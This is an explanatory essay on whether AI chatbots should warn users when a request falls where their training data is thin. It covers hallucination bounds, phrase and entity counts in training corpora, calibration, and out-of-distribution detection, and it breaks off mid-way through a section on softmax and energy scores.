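# Should AI systems tell users when a request falls where their training data is thin?

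## What a warning about thin training data would say

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its facts from a very large body of text. That text may include millions of pages about the Second World War and one sentence about a particular village doctor. The chatbot will answer questions about either in the same fluent prose, so readers can't easily tell whether an answer draws on a lot of text or very little.

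One proposed remedy is a coverage warning, a message to the user that coverage, the amount of training material relevant to their request, is low. The warning leaves open whether the system's answer is right.

### Where thin spots come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. The text doesn't mark statements as true or false, so the model can learn only what follows a pattern or recurs. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that learns to tell cats from dogs using millions of labeled photos. No algorithm could learn to predict the pets' birthdays from the same photos, because a pet's face doesn't indicate when it was born. Spelling follows patterns that a language model can learn, but the model can know a person's birthday only if it encountered the date in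 training. In the research paper behind the explainer, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe that Einstein's birthday appears repeatedly in training text, while another person's may appear once, perhaps in an obituary.

Some text appears in training data far more often than other text. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) used to train RedPajama, an open family of models. "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in that data, and "21, 1848", a fragment of the Communist Manifesto's publication date, about 4,600 times.

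Thin training data causes epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could remove. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, describes a hypothetical image classifier trained on photos of a hundred dogs and one cat. It does tolerably on dogs but fails on many cats and assigns "cat" a very low probability, which more cat photos would fix. Uncertainty that comes from chance, or from ambiguity in the question itself, remains however much data is collected. For example, each ruler measurement of a table will be slightly off, no matter how many came before.

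An input from a different source or population than the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. For a classifier of handwritten digits, handwritten letters are "near" OOD inputs because they resemble the training data, and pictures of clothing are "far" ones. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Valdenegro-Toro's own small trial, an uncertainty score separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.97, but a few shirts and shoes still received very low uncertainty scores. OOD overlaps with thin coverage but isn't the same. A question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as thousands of ordinary birthday questions, even though the training data lacks the answer.

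Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. A system is well calibrated if these estimates match its results, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives at 70 percent confidence are right. Nobody can check calibration from a single answer. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

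A system can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong. Both answered a similar share correctly, 22 and 24 percent respectively. Wrong answers like these are called hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. A coverage warning is milder than abstention because the user still gets an answer and has to decide what to do with it.

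### Coverage is not confidence

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dense coverage | Einstein's birthday | A popular superstition, repeated as fact |
| Thin coverage | 48,317 + 26,955 | The birthday of a little-known researcher |

A model's confidence estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, while a coverage score estimates how much training data the model had for a given request. One estimate could serve for both if nearly every request were either well covered and answered correctly, like a question about Einstein, or thinly covered and answered wrongly, like a question about a little-known researcher.

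The cases in the bottom right cell are the ones that make people want a warning. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A warning about thin training data would have been true and useful there.

The sum 48,317 + 26,955 very possibly appears in no document, but a model that has learned to carry digits will get 75,272. Kalai and colleagues give a clearer example, asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, then R1 did better because of its written reasoning, not its data coverage. Attaching a thin-data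 warning to R1's answer might be accurate, but it would discourage the user from trusting a correct answer.

A warning about thin training data would miss errors on subjects where the data is plentiful but wrong. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a paper on language models in museums, gives the example of the superstition about broken mirrors. Small models gave flat but correct replies, while the largest one repeated the superstition because it is common in text. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) looked for the same problem in autism, a subject with a large literature. It tested 178 people in Spain, and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini as they stood in May 2025, on 28 statements, eighteen of them myths. It reports error rates of 36.2 percent for the people and 44.8 percent for the models. That gap deserves little weight, because the paper's item-by-item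 results show people wrong on about 22 percent of the myths and 28 percent of the facts, which can't average to 36 percent. For what it is worth, the paper describes the models as better at rejecting myths that scientific papers flatly refute, such as that screen time causes autism, than myths about feelings and school. Kalai and colleagues add that training after the pretraining stage does remove some common misconceptions.

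A wrong or inconsistent answer from a model doesn't prove that its training data lacked the answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) tested this in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, using Pythia, a model whose training text is public. They studied the knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can answer from what it learned and those it cannot. Earlier researchers had counted a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues searched the training text and found a document containing the answer for 94.7 percent of the questions that had failed this test. The figure is approximate, because an AI model judged the documents and human annotators agreed with it 82.8 percent of the time. It also doesn't show how thin the material was, since one document was enough to count.

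The two messages also call for different responses. A confidence message might read "there is a 40 percent chance that this is right", and a coverage warning "little of the training text dealt with this league". If confidence is low and coverage is thin, the user could reasonably try pasting in a relevant document. If confidence is low but coverage is dense, the problem probably has another cause, such as an ambiguous question, a dispute among experts, or a calculation too long for the model. If the system searched the web before answering, a coverage warning can be true but irrelevant.

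### What can be thin

"Thin" can describe several things, and a warning that doesn't specify which would leave the user guessing.

- Single facts. The text may cover a person heavily and mention their birthday once. Researchers call a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a singleton.
- Whole topics, such as a minor sports league or a specialised branch of engineering.
- Languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) includes a test, in fifteen languages, of whether one sentence follows from another. When the system acted only on the half of the items where it was most confident, 8 percent of its English decisions were wrong, against 29 percent in Urdu, the worst case. ("Coverage" in that title means the share of requests a system handles.) These are error rates, so thin Urdu data is a likely explanation and no more than that.
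- Recent dates. People have not finished writing about last month.
- Rare combinations of common things. Kalai and colleagues offer "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" Feathers and lead are everywhere in the training text; the question itself may not be, and some models get it wrong.

Partial coverage can be harder to handle than none. OpenAI points out that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

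Of the five, only recency has a published figure. Developers announce a knowledge cutoff, the date up to which they gathered training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models. The specification sheet *Claude Fable 5* lists a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a "training data" cutoff separately. Both fall in January 2026, but the separate lines suggest that training data can be thin just before a cutoff.

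Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". A training cutoff date covers only "recent", so it doesn't help with an obscure event of 1974, with Urdu, or with feathers and lead. The caution about rare and niche topics is general and applies to every model and every request. A warning about thin training data would have to be specific to the user's request.

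### An engineer's proposal

At the end of 2025, an engineer with twenty years in aerospace made the case for such warnings in a forum post. Aerospace engineers can't test every combination of heat, load and vibration before a first flight, so they rely on models and insist on knowing the conditions under which each model has been shown to be accurate. For example, wind-tunnel tests might confirm an aerodynamic model to within 5 percent between Mach 0.7 and 0.85, at angles of attack from −5 to +10 degrees. Engineers trust the model within those limits and treat its output as extrapolation beyond them. Chatbots come with no such stated limits, and the engineer wanted them to tell users whether an answer falls within or near their training data or stretches beyond it.

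The idea works in one dimension. Valdenegro-Toro shows a model that learned a sine wave only between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions go wrong and the uncertainty it reports grows. Language has no single axis like this, and the engineer conceded that telling interpolation from extrapolation is far harder with language.

The proposal scores each request on three questions. How densely does the training data cover the topic (95, 66 or 33 percent)? Does the particular problem lie inside the range of that data and close to known examples (from 95 down to 25 percent)? Does the answer hold steady when someone rewords the question (95, 75 or 50 percent)? Multiplying the three gives an overall confidence. For a user who lists some symptoms and asks whether they have Lyme disease, the topic is dense, the specific diagnosis is an extrapolation, and the answer is unstable:

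0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 0.12

So the system would report 12 percent and refer the user to a doctor. For the minimum wire gauge on a 20-amp circuit, all three scores are 95 percent and their product is 86 percent.

The engineer offered these numbers as illustrations, and admitted that the three factors depend on one another and need a more rigorous combination. The trouble is real. Two probabilities multiply to give the chance of both events only if the events are independent; otherwise the rule is P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). Thin data is one of the reasons an answer wobbles, so a low mark for coverage and a low mark for stability may be the same gap, and the product counts it twice. If all anyone knows is that three conditions have chances of 95, 25 and 50 percent, the chance that all three hold could be anything from 0 to 25 percent. Twelve is one point in that range. (For the wire gauge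 the range is 85 to 95 percent, so the assumption does much less damage.)

Multiplying the three percentages would be wrong even if they were independent. The engineer defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, so all three percentages estimate the same quantity, and multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying the readings of three thermometers. Under this formula, ten checks that each returned 95 percent would give the user a confidence of 60 percent, even though every check was reassuring.

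In the Lyme example, the answer is uncertain largely because the symptoms fit several illnesses and nobody has examined the patient. Medical text on Lyme disease is already plentiful, and training on more of it would not resolve that uncertainty, though a blood test might. A warning about thin training data is therefore mostly not what the user needs in this case.

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a later paper by the same engineer, tested the ideas on four models with 640 questions about eight sports leagues, from the NFL down to Finnish women's basketball. Half the questions asked for the total playing time of a season, with web search on, and half asked for the winning team's score in a final, with search off. The models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy on the harder questions (an R² of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line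 fit). The consistency of a model's answers when it was asked the same question five times tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.94, which rose to 0.995 after the engineer dropped the cases where a model declined the easier question.

The revised procedure uses coverage as a gate instead of multiplying by it. The user first asks the model a simple, checkable question on the topic with search off, and doesn't use the model for that topic if it can't answer. If it can, the user asks the real question several times and checks how much the answers vary. This seems a sounder way to use the same measurements, although the correlation between average accuracy and steadiness makes it look better than it is. One stray answer in five lowers both numbers, so they are partly correlated by construction. The gate can also fail, because some models answer questions they lack the training data for. When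 asked about finals after its training cutoff, Gemini 3 Flash gave an answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0 percent for ChatGPT-5-mini. The gate did catch one error that checking steadiness alone would have missed. ChatGPT-5-mini declined the easier question about the Finnish league, and on the harder one it consistently guessed too many games in the season. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also reports that repeated sampling can confidently reproduce a shared error. It found that a fixed mixture of confidence signals failed to carry over between two families of models, which is evidence against using any formula with weights set in advance.

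There are serious reasons to doubt that the warning is worth building. It may be redundant, because users who already have a well-calibrated confidence estimate know how far to trust an answer, and coverage only partly explains why. Zhang and colleagues found that counts from the training text only weakly predicted errors on their own. Adding them to the model's own probabilities raised the best error detector's accuracy from 64 to 73 percent on one set of questions and by less than two points on two others. The warning may also be impossible to verify. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and other sources such as synthetic data, and no outsider could use that description to check a warning about Finnish basketball. The engineer's own advisers thought leading developers were very unlikely to release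 anything more detailed. Finally, users may ignore the warning. Many requests are specific, and training data on specific topics is often thin, so an honest system might have to show the warning many times a day to users who mostly find that the answer was fine.

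## Counting training examples, and whether low counts predict wrong answers

A developer that still has its training text could base a coverage warning on how often the subject of a request appears there. Whether users should care about that count depends on how well low counts predict wrong answers. Theory links the two for one narrow class of facts, but the link is weaker for real questions.

### Estimating what the training data lacks

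The number of facts that appear exactly once in a dataset gives a fair idea of how much the dataset leaves out. For example, a training set might hold ten sentences about birthdays, with four on Einstein's, three on Marie Curie's and one each on three villagers. If we leave out one sentence at a time, the person it mentions is missing from the other nine in three cases out of ten, so the next birthday sentence has about a 30 percent chance of being about somebody new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of singletons (items seen exactly once) by the number of observations to estimate the missing mass, which is the share of future observations that will be of something not in the sample.

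Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to derive a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. They assume that the training documents are error-free and each hold at most one arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate last Tuesday and where, and that the model produces text without a prompt. In their sense, a model is calibrated if, when it produces each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements appear in real text with an average frequency of z.

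A calibrated model then has to give unseen statements about as much probability as real text will, which in the birthday example is 30 percent. The facts follow no pattern, so the model has nothing to go on in choosing among the unseen statements. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, since for each lunch that somebody ate there are countless lunches they didn't. Nearly all of the 30 percent therefore goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version holds with probability of at least 99 percent, where n is the number of training documents:

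hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. But titles of academic papers appear on CVs, in indexes and in other papers' references, so few appear only once, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Models still do, perhaps because they lack capacity. Adding more text doesn't necessarily eliminate items that appear only once, because in many natural collections they remain a constant fraction however large the collection grows.

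Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that appears exactly once among N training examples with a real answer attached, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N. Each question has one right answer, which chance picks independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. Again with probability of at least 99 percent:

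error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and a perfectly calibrated model has seen 100 million training examples about birthdays, the lower bound on its error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so it gets at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. The same theorem gives an upper limit of about 20.1 percent for the best calibrated method, so the lower bound is fairly tight. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

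The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many people the training data omits. It doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. A model that memorised every sentence would answer questions about singletons correctly and still err on the people the data omits. The theory therefore concerns counts of zero, and experiments are needed to find how many mentions are enough for a correct answer. The theorem also describes a whole population of questions, in the same proportions as in the training data. It doesn't give the probability of error for a single request, which a warning needs. Users would see more errors if obscure people made up a larger share of their questions than of the training data's mentions.

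The bound meaningfully constrains only base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Pretraining drives miscalibration toward zero, because if the model's probabilities were off in this sense, rescaling them would improve its predictions. Later training can break the calibration. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues say finished chatbots don't behave more like this because benchmarks reward guessing. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofact" is another word for a singleton), tested both terms of the bound in small simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate. When they gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6 percent of the corpus, calibration got worse and in some runs hallucination halved.

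Could a model avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration altogether? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework it can do so only by never producing anything new. Their innovation rate is the probability that a model's output is a statement absent from its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, U the number of statements absent from the training data, and q the chance we accept that the bound fails. If every absent statement is equally likely to be true, then

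hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (q × U))

With K at 1,000, U at a million and q at 5 percent, the bracketed term is 0.98. If new statements make up 10 percent of a model's output, there is at least a 95 percent probability that falsehoods make up at least 9.8 percent of it. Most of the new statements will be false if the model spreads its output across many of them, because true ones are rare, and a model that concentrates on a single new statement has no grounds for picking a true one.

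Corpus size doesn't appear in this bound, though more text may still lower the innovation rate. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows. In this example it rules nothing out beyond about 50 training statements, so it left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava tested toy models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, using one human judge and four AI judges, and found that innovation and hallucination rose together. However, "hallucination" meant only that the output didn't read like a review, which is a weak proxy for falsehood.

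All of this assumes that unseen statements look equally plausible. That is roughly right for the birthday and sandwich examples, but wrong for many of the questions people ask.

### Counting phrases in a trillion tokens

A coverage score for a single request has to come from searching the training text. Reading a trillion tokens for each question would take far too long, so researchers build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there, so all the places where "Communist Manifesto" begins are next to one another. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and the distance between the two gives the count. In the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama's training data, each search takes about 41 halvings.

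Zhang and colleagues turn these lookups into a score in four steps.

1. Split the question into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
2. Take every run of one to five consecutive tokens. These runs are called n-grams.
3. Have GPT-4o list the question's key phrases, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto", and add variants in spacing and capitals.
4. Look up every n-gram and key phrase, and average the counts, separately for each length and for the key phrases.

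Their example question opens with a date, "Published on Feb 21, 1848", and asks who the two authors responsible for the Communist Manifesto were. Here are five of its three-token phrases, with the counts added up over all the parts of the corpus that they indexed. ("Manifesto" qualifies because the tokenizer cuts it into "Man", "if" and "esto".)

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Published on Feb | 12,812 |
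| on Feb 21 | 28,923 |
| 21, 1848 | 4,649 |
| for the Communist | 56,306 |
| Manifesto | 1,616,091 |

The average of the five counts is 343,756, and "Manifesto" supplies 94 percent of the total. Without it, the average falls to about 25,700. A plain average mostly reflects the most common phrase in the question, so one famous word can hide a rare phrase elsewhere in the question. None of the five counts measures how often Marx and Engels appear in the text as the authors, which is the fact needed to answer the question. "Published on Feb", for example, is common because web pages carry dates.

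Zhang and colleagues then had two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer questions from three sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for facts without supplying any text, while CoQA supplies a passage and asks about it. In the main test, they counted an answer as a hallucination unless it exactly matched a reference answer. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, counts from the question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, the counts had no measurable relation to accuracy, as one would expect when the passage contains the answer.

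On all three sets, the model's own probabilities predicted wrong answers better than any of the counts did. The measure was a crude form of confidence, the answer's average log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token as it wrote, averaged over the answer.

In counts of the phrases in the answer, very frequent phrases were often false, because the model was falling back on memorised or templated wording. Among rarer phrases, which tended to be real names, a higher count went with a true answer. A rule that trusted answers more when their words occurred more often would therefore fail worst on the most common phrases. The clearest positive result came from CoQA, where answers that occurred often in the training text were more likely to match the reference, though this relation weakened under a looser standard of matching.

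Zhang and colleagues tested whether counts improve predictions based on log-probability. They trained small classifiers on sets in which half the answers were wrong, so that guessing would score 50 percent. On TriviaQA, the best classifier without counts scored 77.6 percent and the best one with them scored 78.1, a difference well inside the variation between runs. On NQ-Open the gain was nine points, but accuracy varied widely. Across five runs the standard deviation was 12.6 points for the classifier without counts and 6.6 for the one with them, and a small neural network given the counts scored only 58.8 percent.

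Some of that gain also has little to do with coverage. The decision tree for NQ-Open picked out a cluster of 57 wrong answers, and in every example the paper prints from that cluster, the model answered only "Q:", the start of another question. One of the prompts asked when the Tower of London was finished. This was a formatting fault, which the counts were useful for detecting, but a warning about thin training data on the Tower of London would have misidentified the problem.

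Exact phrases are also a poor unit to count when deciding whether to warn users. In NQ-Open, 44 percent of the five-token phrases and 21 percent of the four-token ones occur nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many of these are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him", so a system that warned whenever a phrase had a count of zero would warn about nearly everything.

### Counting people and facts

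The idea that models more often give wrong answers about rare subjects comes from studies that counted mentions of named things, whatever the wording around them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when about ten such documents existed and over 55 percent when there were 10,000. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, with and without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply without those documents on questions that had originally had many, which points to a causal link. People who could read the source passages did best on the rarest questions,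 so those questions weren't simply harder.

A rise in accuracy from 25 to 55 percent is compatible with an AUROC of 0.6, although it sounds like a much stronger effect. Suppose half of all questions had ten documents each and were answered with 25 percent accuracy, while the other half had 10,000 each and were answered with 55 percent accuracy. The document count would then separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Many well-covered questions still get wrong answers, and many thinly covered ones get right answers. These cases don't show up in a curve of averages, but they come up regularly when a system attaches warnings to individual requests.

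The number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, and these are the cases a warning is meant for. If a user asks a question about Dante whose answer is Florence, the system can identify Dante from the request, but it would already need the answer to count the documents that mention both.

Newer models with public training data show the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through six stages of its training. The more often a fact appeared in the text, the more likely the model was to recall it, in every language tested. This relation appeared early and grew stronger as training continued. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured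 how well a simple linear formula captures the step from a subject to its answer inside OLMo models. That score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject and 0.59 for counts of the answer. The score measures how a model stores facts rather than how accurately it answers, but counts of the pair were again more predictive than counts of the subject alone.

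Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduced RedirectQA, a test that asks for the same fact under different names. The names come from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers from one name for a thing to another. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Conversely, it was wrong about which sport José García Castro played but right when the question called him "Pepillo II". All 13 models in the study, including GPT-4o-mini, showed this kind of inconsistency. Differences in spelling and punctuation did little harm, while initials such as NYT for *The New York Times* did a lot.

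For the models whose training text could be searched, accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used in the question. It also rose with the total frequency of the person or thing under all names, often even after accounting for the frequency of the name used. A coverage score that searched only for "Jack Back" would understate how much the training text said about the man. Combining the counts for all his names would hide the fact that the model can't always connect one name to another. I would want both counts, though that would require a list of every name for each person or thing.

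When the correct answer isn't known in advance, a system can let the model answer first and then count. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with OLMo-2 and the 4 trillion tokens of its training data to decide when a model should stop and fetch documents from Wikipedia. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question appear in the training data, and searches if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, the system also checks each claim that links two named things by counting how often both occur within the same 1,000 tokens. If they never do, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence. In one case, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. A rival method based on the model's internal signals registered little uncertainty about the name, but Camerini and the film never appeared together in the training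 text.

On questions that require chaining several facts, the system beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 percentage points. The largest OLMo-2 model, for instance, answered 41.6 percent of HotpotQA questions exactly right, against 30.8 percent with the best alternative. We can't attribute all of the gain to the counts, because the system also words its searches differently from the other methods. The first check may contribute little. Raising its threshold from 1,000 to 10 million left the results stable, so it probably decides few cases.

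The second check is more interesting for warnings because a count of zero for a claimed pair is a reason for alarm, while a positive count is only weak reassurance. Two names can share a page for many reasons. A warning based on this check would have to come after the answer. It would concern one claim, such as the director's name, which seems more useful than saying that training data on the topic is thin.

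Min and colleagues also used the OLMo-2 text as a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of other models. On one question set, their method beat the best rival method by 14 points with Qwen2.5-32B and by about 9 with GPT-5-chat. The stand-in works because large web corpora are similar enough to one another. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions across five corpora and found rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. An outsider could therefore make a fair guess at what a closed model's training data covers, at least for facts on the public web.

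Other tools work backward from the output. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word, fast enough to use while reading the answer. Someone who wonders whether the training data supports an answer can read the matching documents, which is better than a number. But the tool can miss text that has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on windows longer than fifteen it fell 30 to 45 points behind the paper's preferred method in ranking the true source, because each renamed variable broke the match. An empty result therefore doesn't establish that the training data had nothing relevant, since the data may contain the same thing in other words.

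### Right answers without coverage

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign of how quickly such results are arriving. Nobody had found a counterexample before, so no training set contained this one.

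Any theory in which a count of zero means a wrong answer has to exclude this case, and Kalai and Vempala do. Their floor applies only to arbitrary facts, not to what they call systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules. Neither Claude nor anyone else could have derived Adam Kalai's birthday, but a proposed counterexample can be checked using the rules of algebra.

The case also shows that measured coverage depends on what one counts. Mathematicians had written about the Jacobian conjecture for decades, so a search for the phrase would find many examples, while a search for the counterexample would find none. A warning based on the second search would have been true, but it would not have helped readers decide whether to believe the result, because for that they would have to check the algebra.

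Many statements fall between birthdays and theorems, in that the data makes them plausible without settling them. Uzunoglu and colleagues rework Kalai and Vempala's theory to cover these statements. They drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and mark off a "frontier" of promising candidates. Discoveries and hallucinations both come from this frontier, and the ratio between them depends on how promising the candidates are. A model makes one discovery for each falsehood if the candidates it proposes have an even chance of being true, and one for every nine falsehoods if the chance is one in ten.

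The researchers tested the theory on new materials. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas using a November 2024 version of a materials database. The models then had to give the exact formulas of materials added to the database by September 2025. The researchers varied the share of singletons in the training set from none to all, while keeping its size fixed. Both models correctly named steadily more new materials as the share of singletons rose. A similar test on DNA sequences gave the same result. When gpt-oss-20b had to name held-out materials from the 2024 database itself, a higher share of singletons led to more correct discoveries but also more false ones. Training the model on the same data three or five times eliminated the benefit and made its calibration worse.

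In the materials test, a singleton is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs once. This is a looser unit than a single fact, but the experiment still raises a problem for a warning that treats thin data as a defect. A chemist who asks for a compound that nobody has made wants an answer from outside the training data. The warning would appear on every such request, whether the suggested compound was good or bad.

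### Wrong answers despite coverage

Counts also miss errors on subjects that the training data covers heavily. The broken-mirror superstition is one kind, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) produced another under controlled conditions. The study used 100 invented people, in 50 pairs, and trained models on exactly 40 sentences about each person. Only the share of those sentences linking a person to a given institution changed between runs. As that share changed, so did the answer that a model preferred, even though a count of mentions would have been identical in every run.

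*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that a very frequent association in the training data can act as a shortcut and override evidence in the user's prompt that favours a different answer. Heavy coverage of that association then makes the error more likely.

Contracts often define ordinary words in unusual ways. A distribution agreement may define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in Exhibit A, and a later clause may require the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. A model that sees only the later clause will tend to apply the word's usual meaning, since there is no sign in the clause of a special definition. Wu and Xiao (2026) studied this problem in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, using multiple-choice questions about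 real contracts, community glossaries, a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation and two invented workplaces with their own jargon.

In the invented workplaces, the researchers controlled which words were made up and which were common words with a new meaning. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 percent of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25 percent for made-up words and 15 percent for words in their usual sense. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors but in the same order, at 37, 13 and 4 percent. Both models made the most errors on the redefined common words, although a coverage score would rank the made-up words as the riskiest because they are the rarest.

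The models' answers gave little indication of when they were wrong. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek each question ten more times and also had it state its confidence. Disagreement among the ten answers predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.616, and stated confidence with 0.617. On redefined common words the figures were 0.557 and 0.463, the second slightly worse than guessing. Of 229 errors in a larger set of questions from the same workplaces, the model repeated 93 identically in all ten samples. A majority vote corrected only 38 percent of the errors.

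Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing information. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70 to 97 percent when it was given the source's definition, but only to 71 percent when it wrote its own definition from general knowledge without seeing the source. Definitions helped much less on the real contracts, where GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 79 to 84 percent, perhaps partly because the definitions refer to exhibits and other clauses. Models also drafted the questions and the answer key. Two other models checked a sample of 20 answers from each set, and both endorsed 18 for the invented workplaces but only 13 for the contracts, so the contract results are less reliable.

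These results suggest that even a good confidence estimate can't replace a coverage warning, because a model that lacks something essential can give the same wrong answer every time and report high confidence in it. Counting training examples wouldn't have revealed the gap here either. Predicting DeepSeek's errors on the invented workplaces from the term's frequency or rarity, whichever worked better, gave an AUROC of 0.54, and the figure never exceeded 0.63 across all the models and sources. Training data about trademarks is plentiful, but the model was missing one line of the contract. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests, the passages that a search gave the model included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. A system that has the whole contract could check for missing definitions by looking up each capitalised term before it answers.

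## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without the training data

Most organisations that use a language model have no copy of its training text, so they can't count what is in it. They could use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which works from the trained model and needs at most summary statistics from the training data. Researchers developed most of these detectors for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. A classifier's training set is usually small enough for researchers to know what it lacks, so they can check whether a detector works.

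### Four ways to score an input

A classifier gives each category a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of category c is

p(c) = e^(f_c) ÷ Σ e^(f_i)

The simplest detector, maximum softmax probability, flags an input as unfamiliar if the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is low. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives a photo logits of 9, 1 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities, the largest of which is 0.9993, so the detector treats the photo as familiar.

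Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 2, −6 and −6 also give 0.9993, although every category now has a much weaker score. The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −T × log Σ e^(f_i ÷ T)

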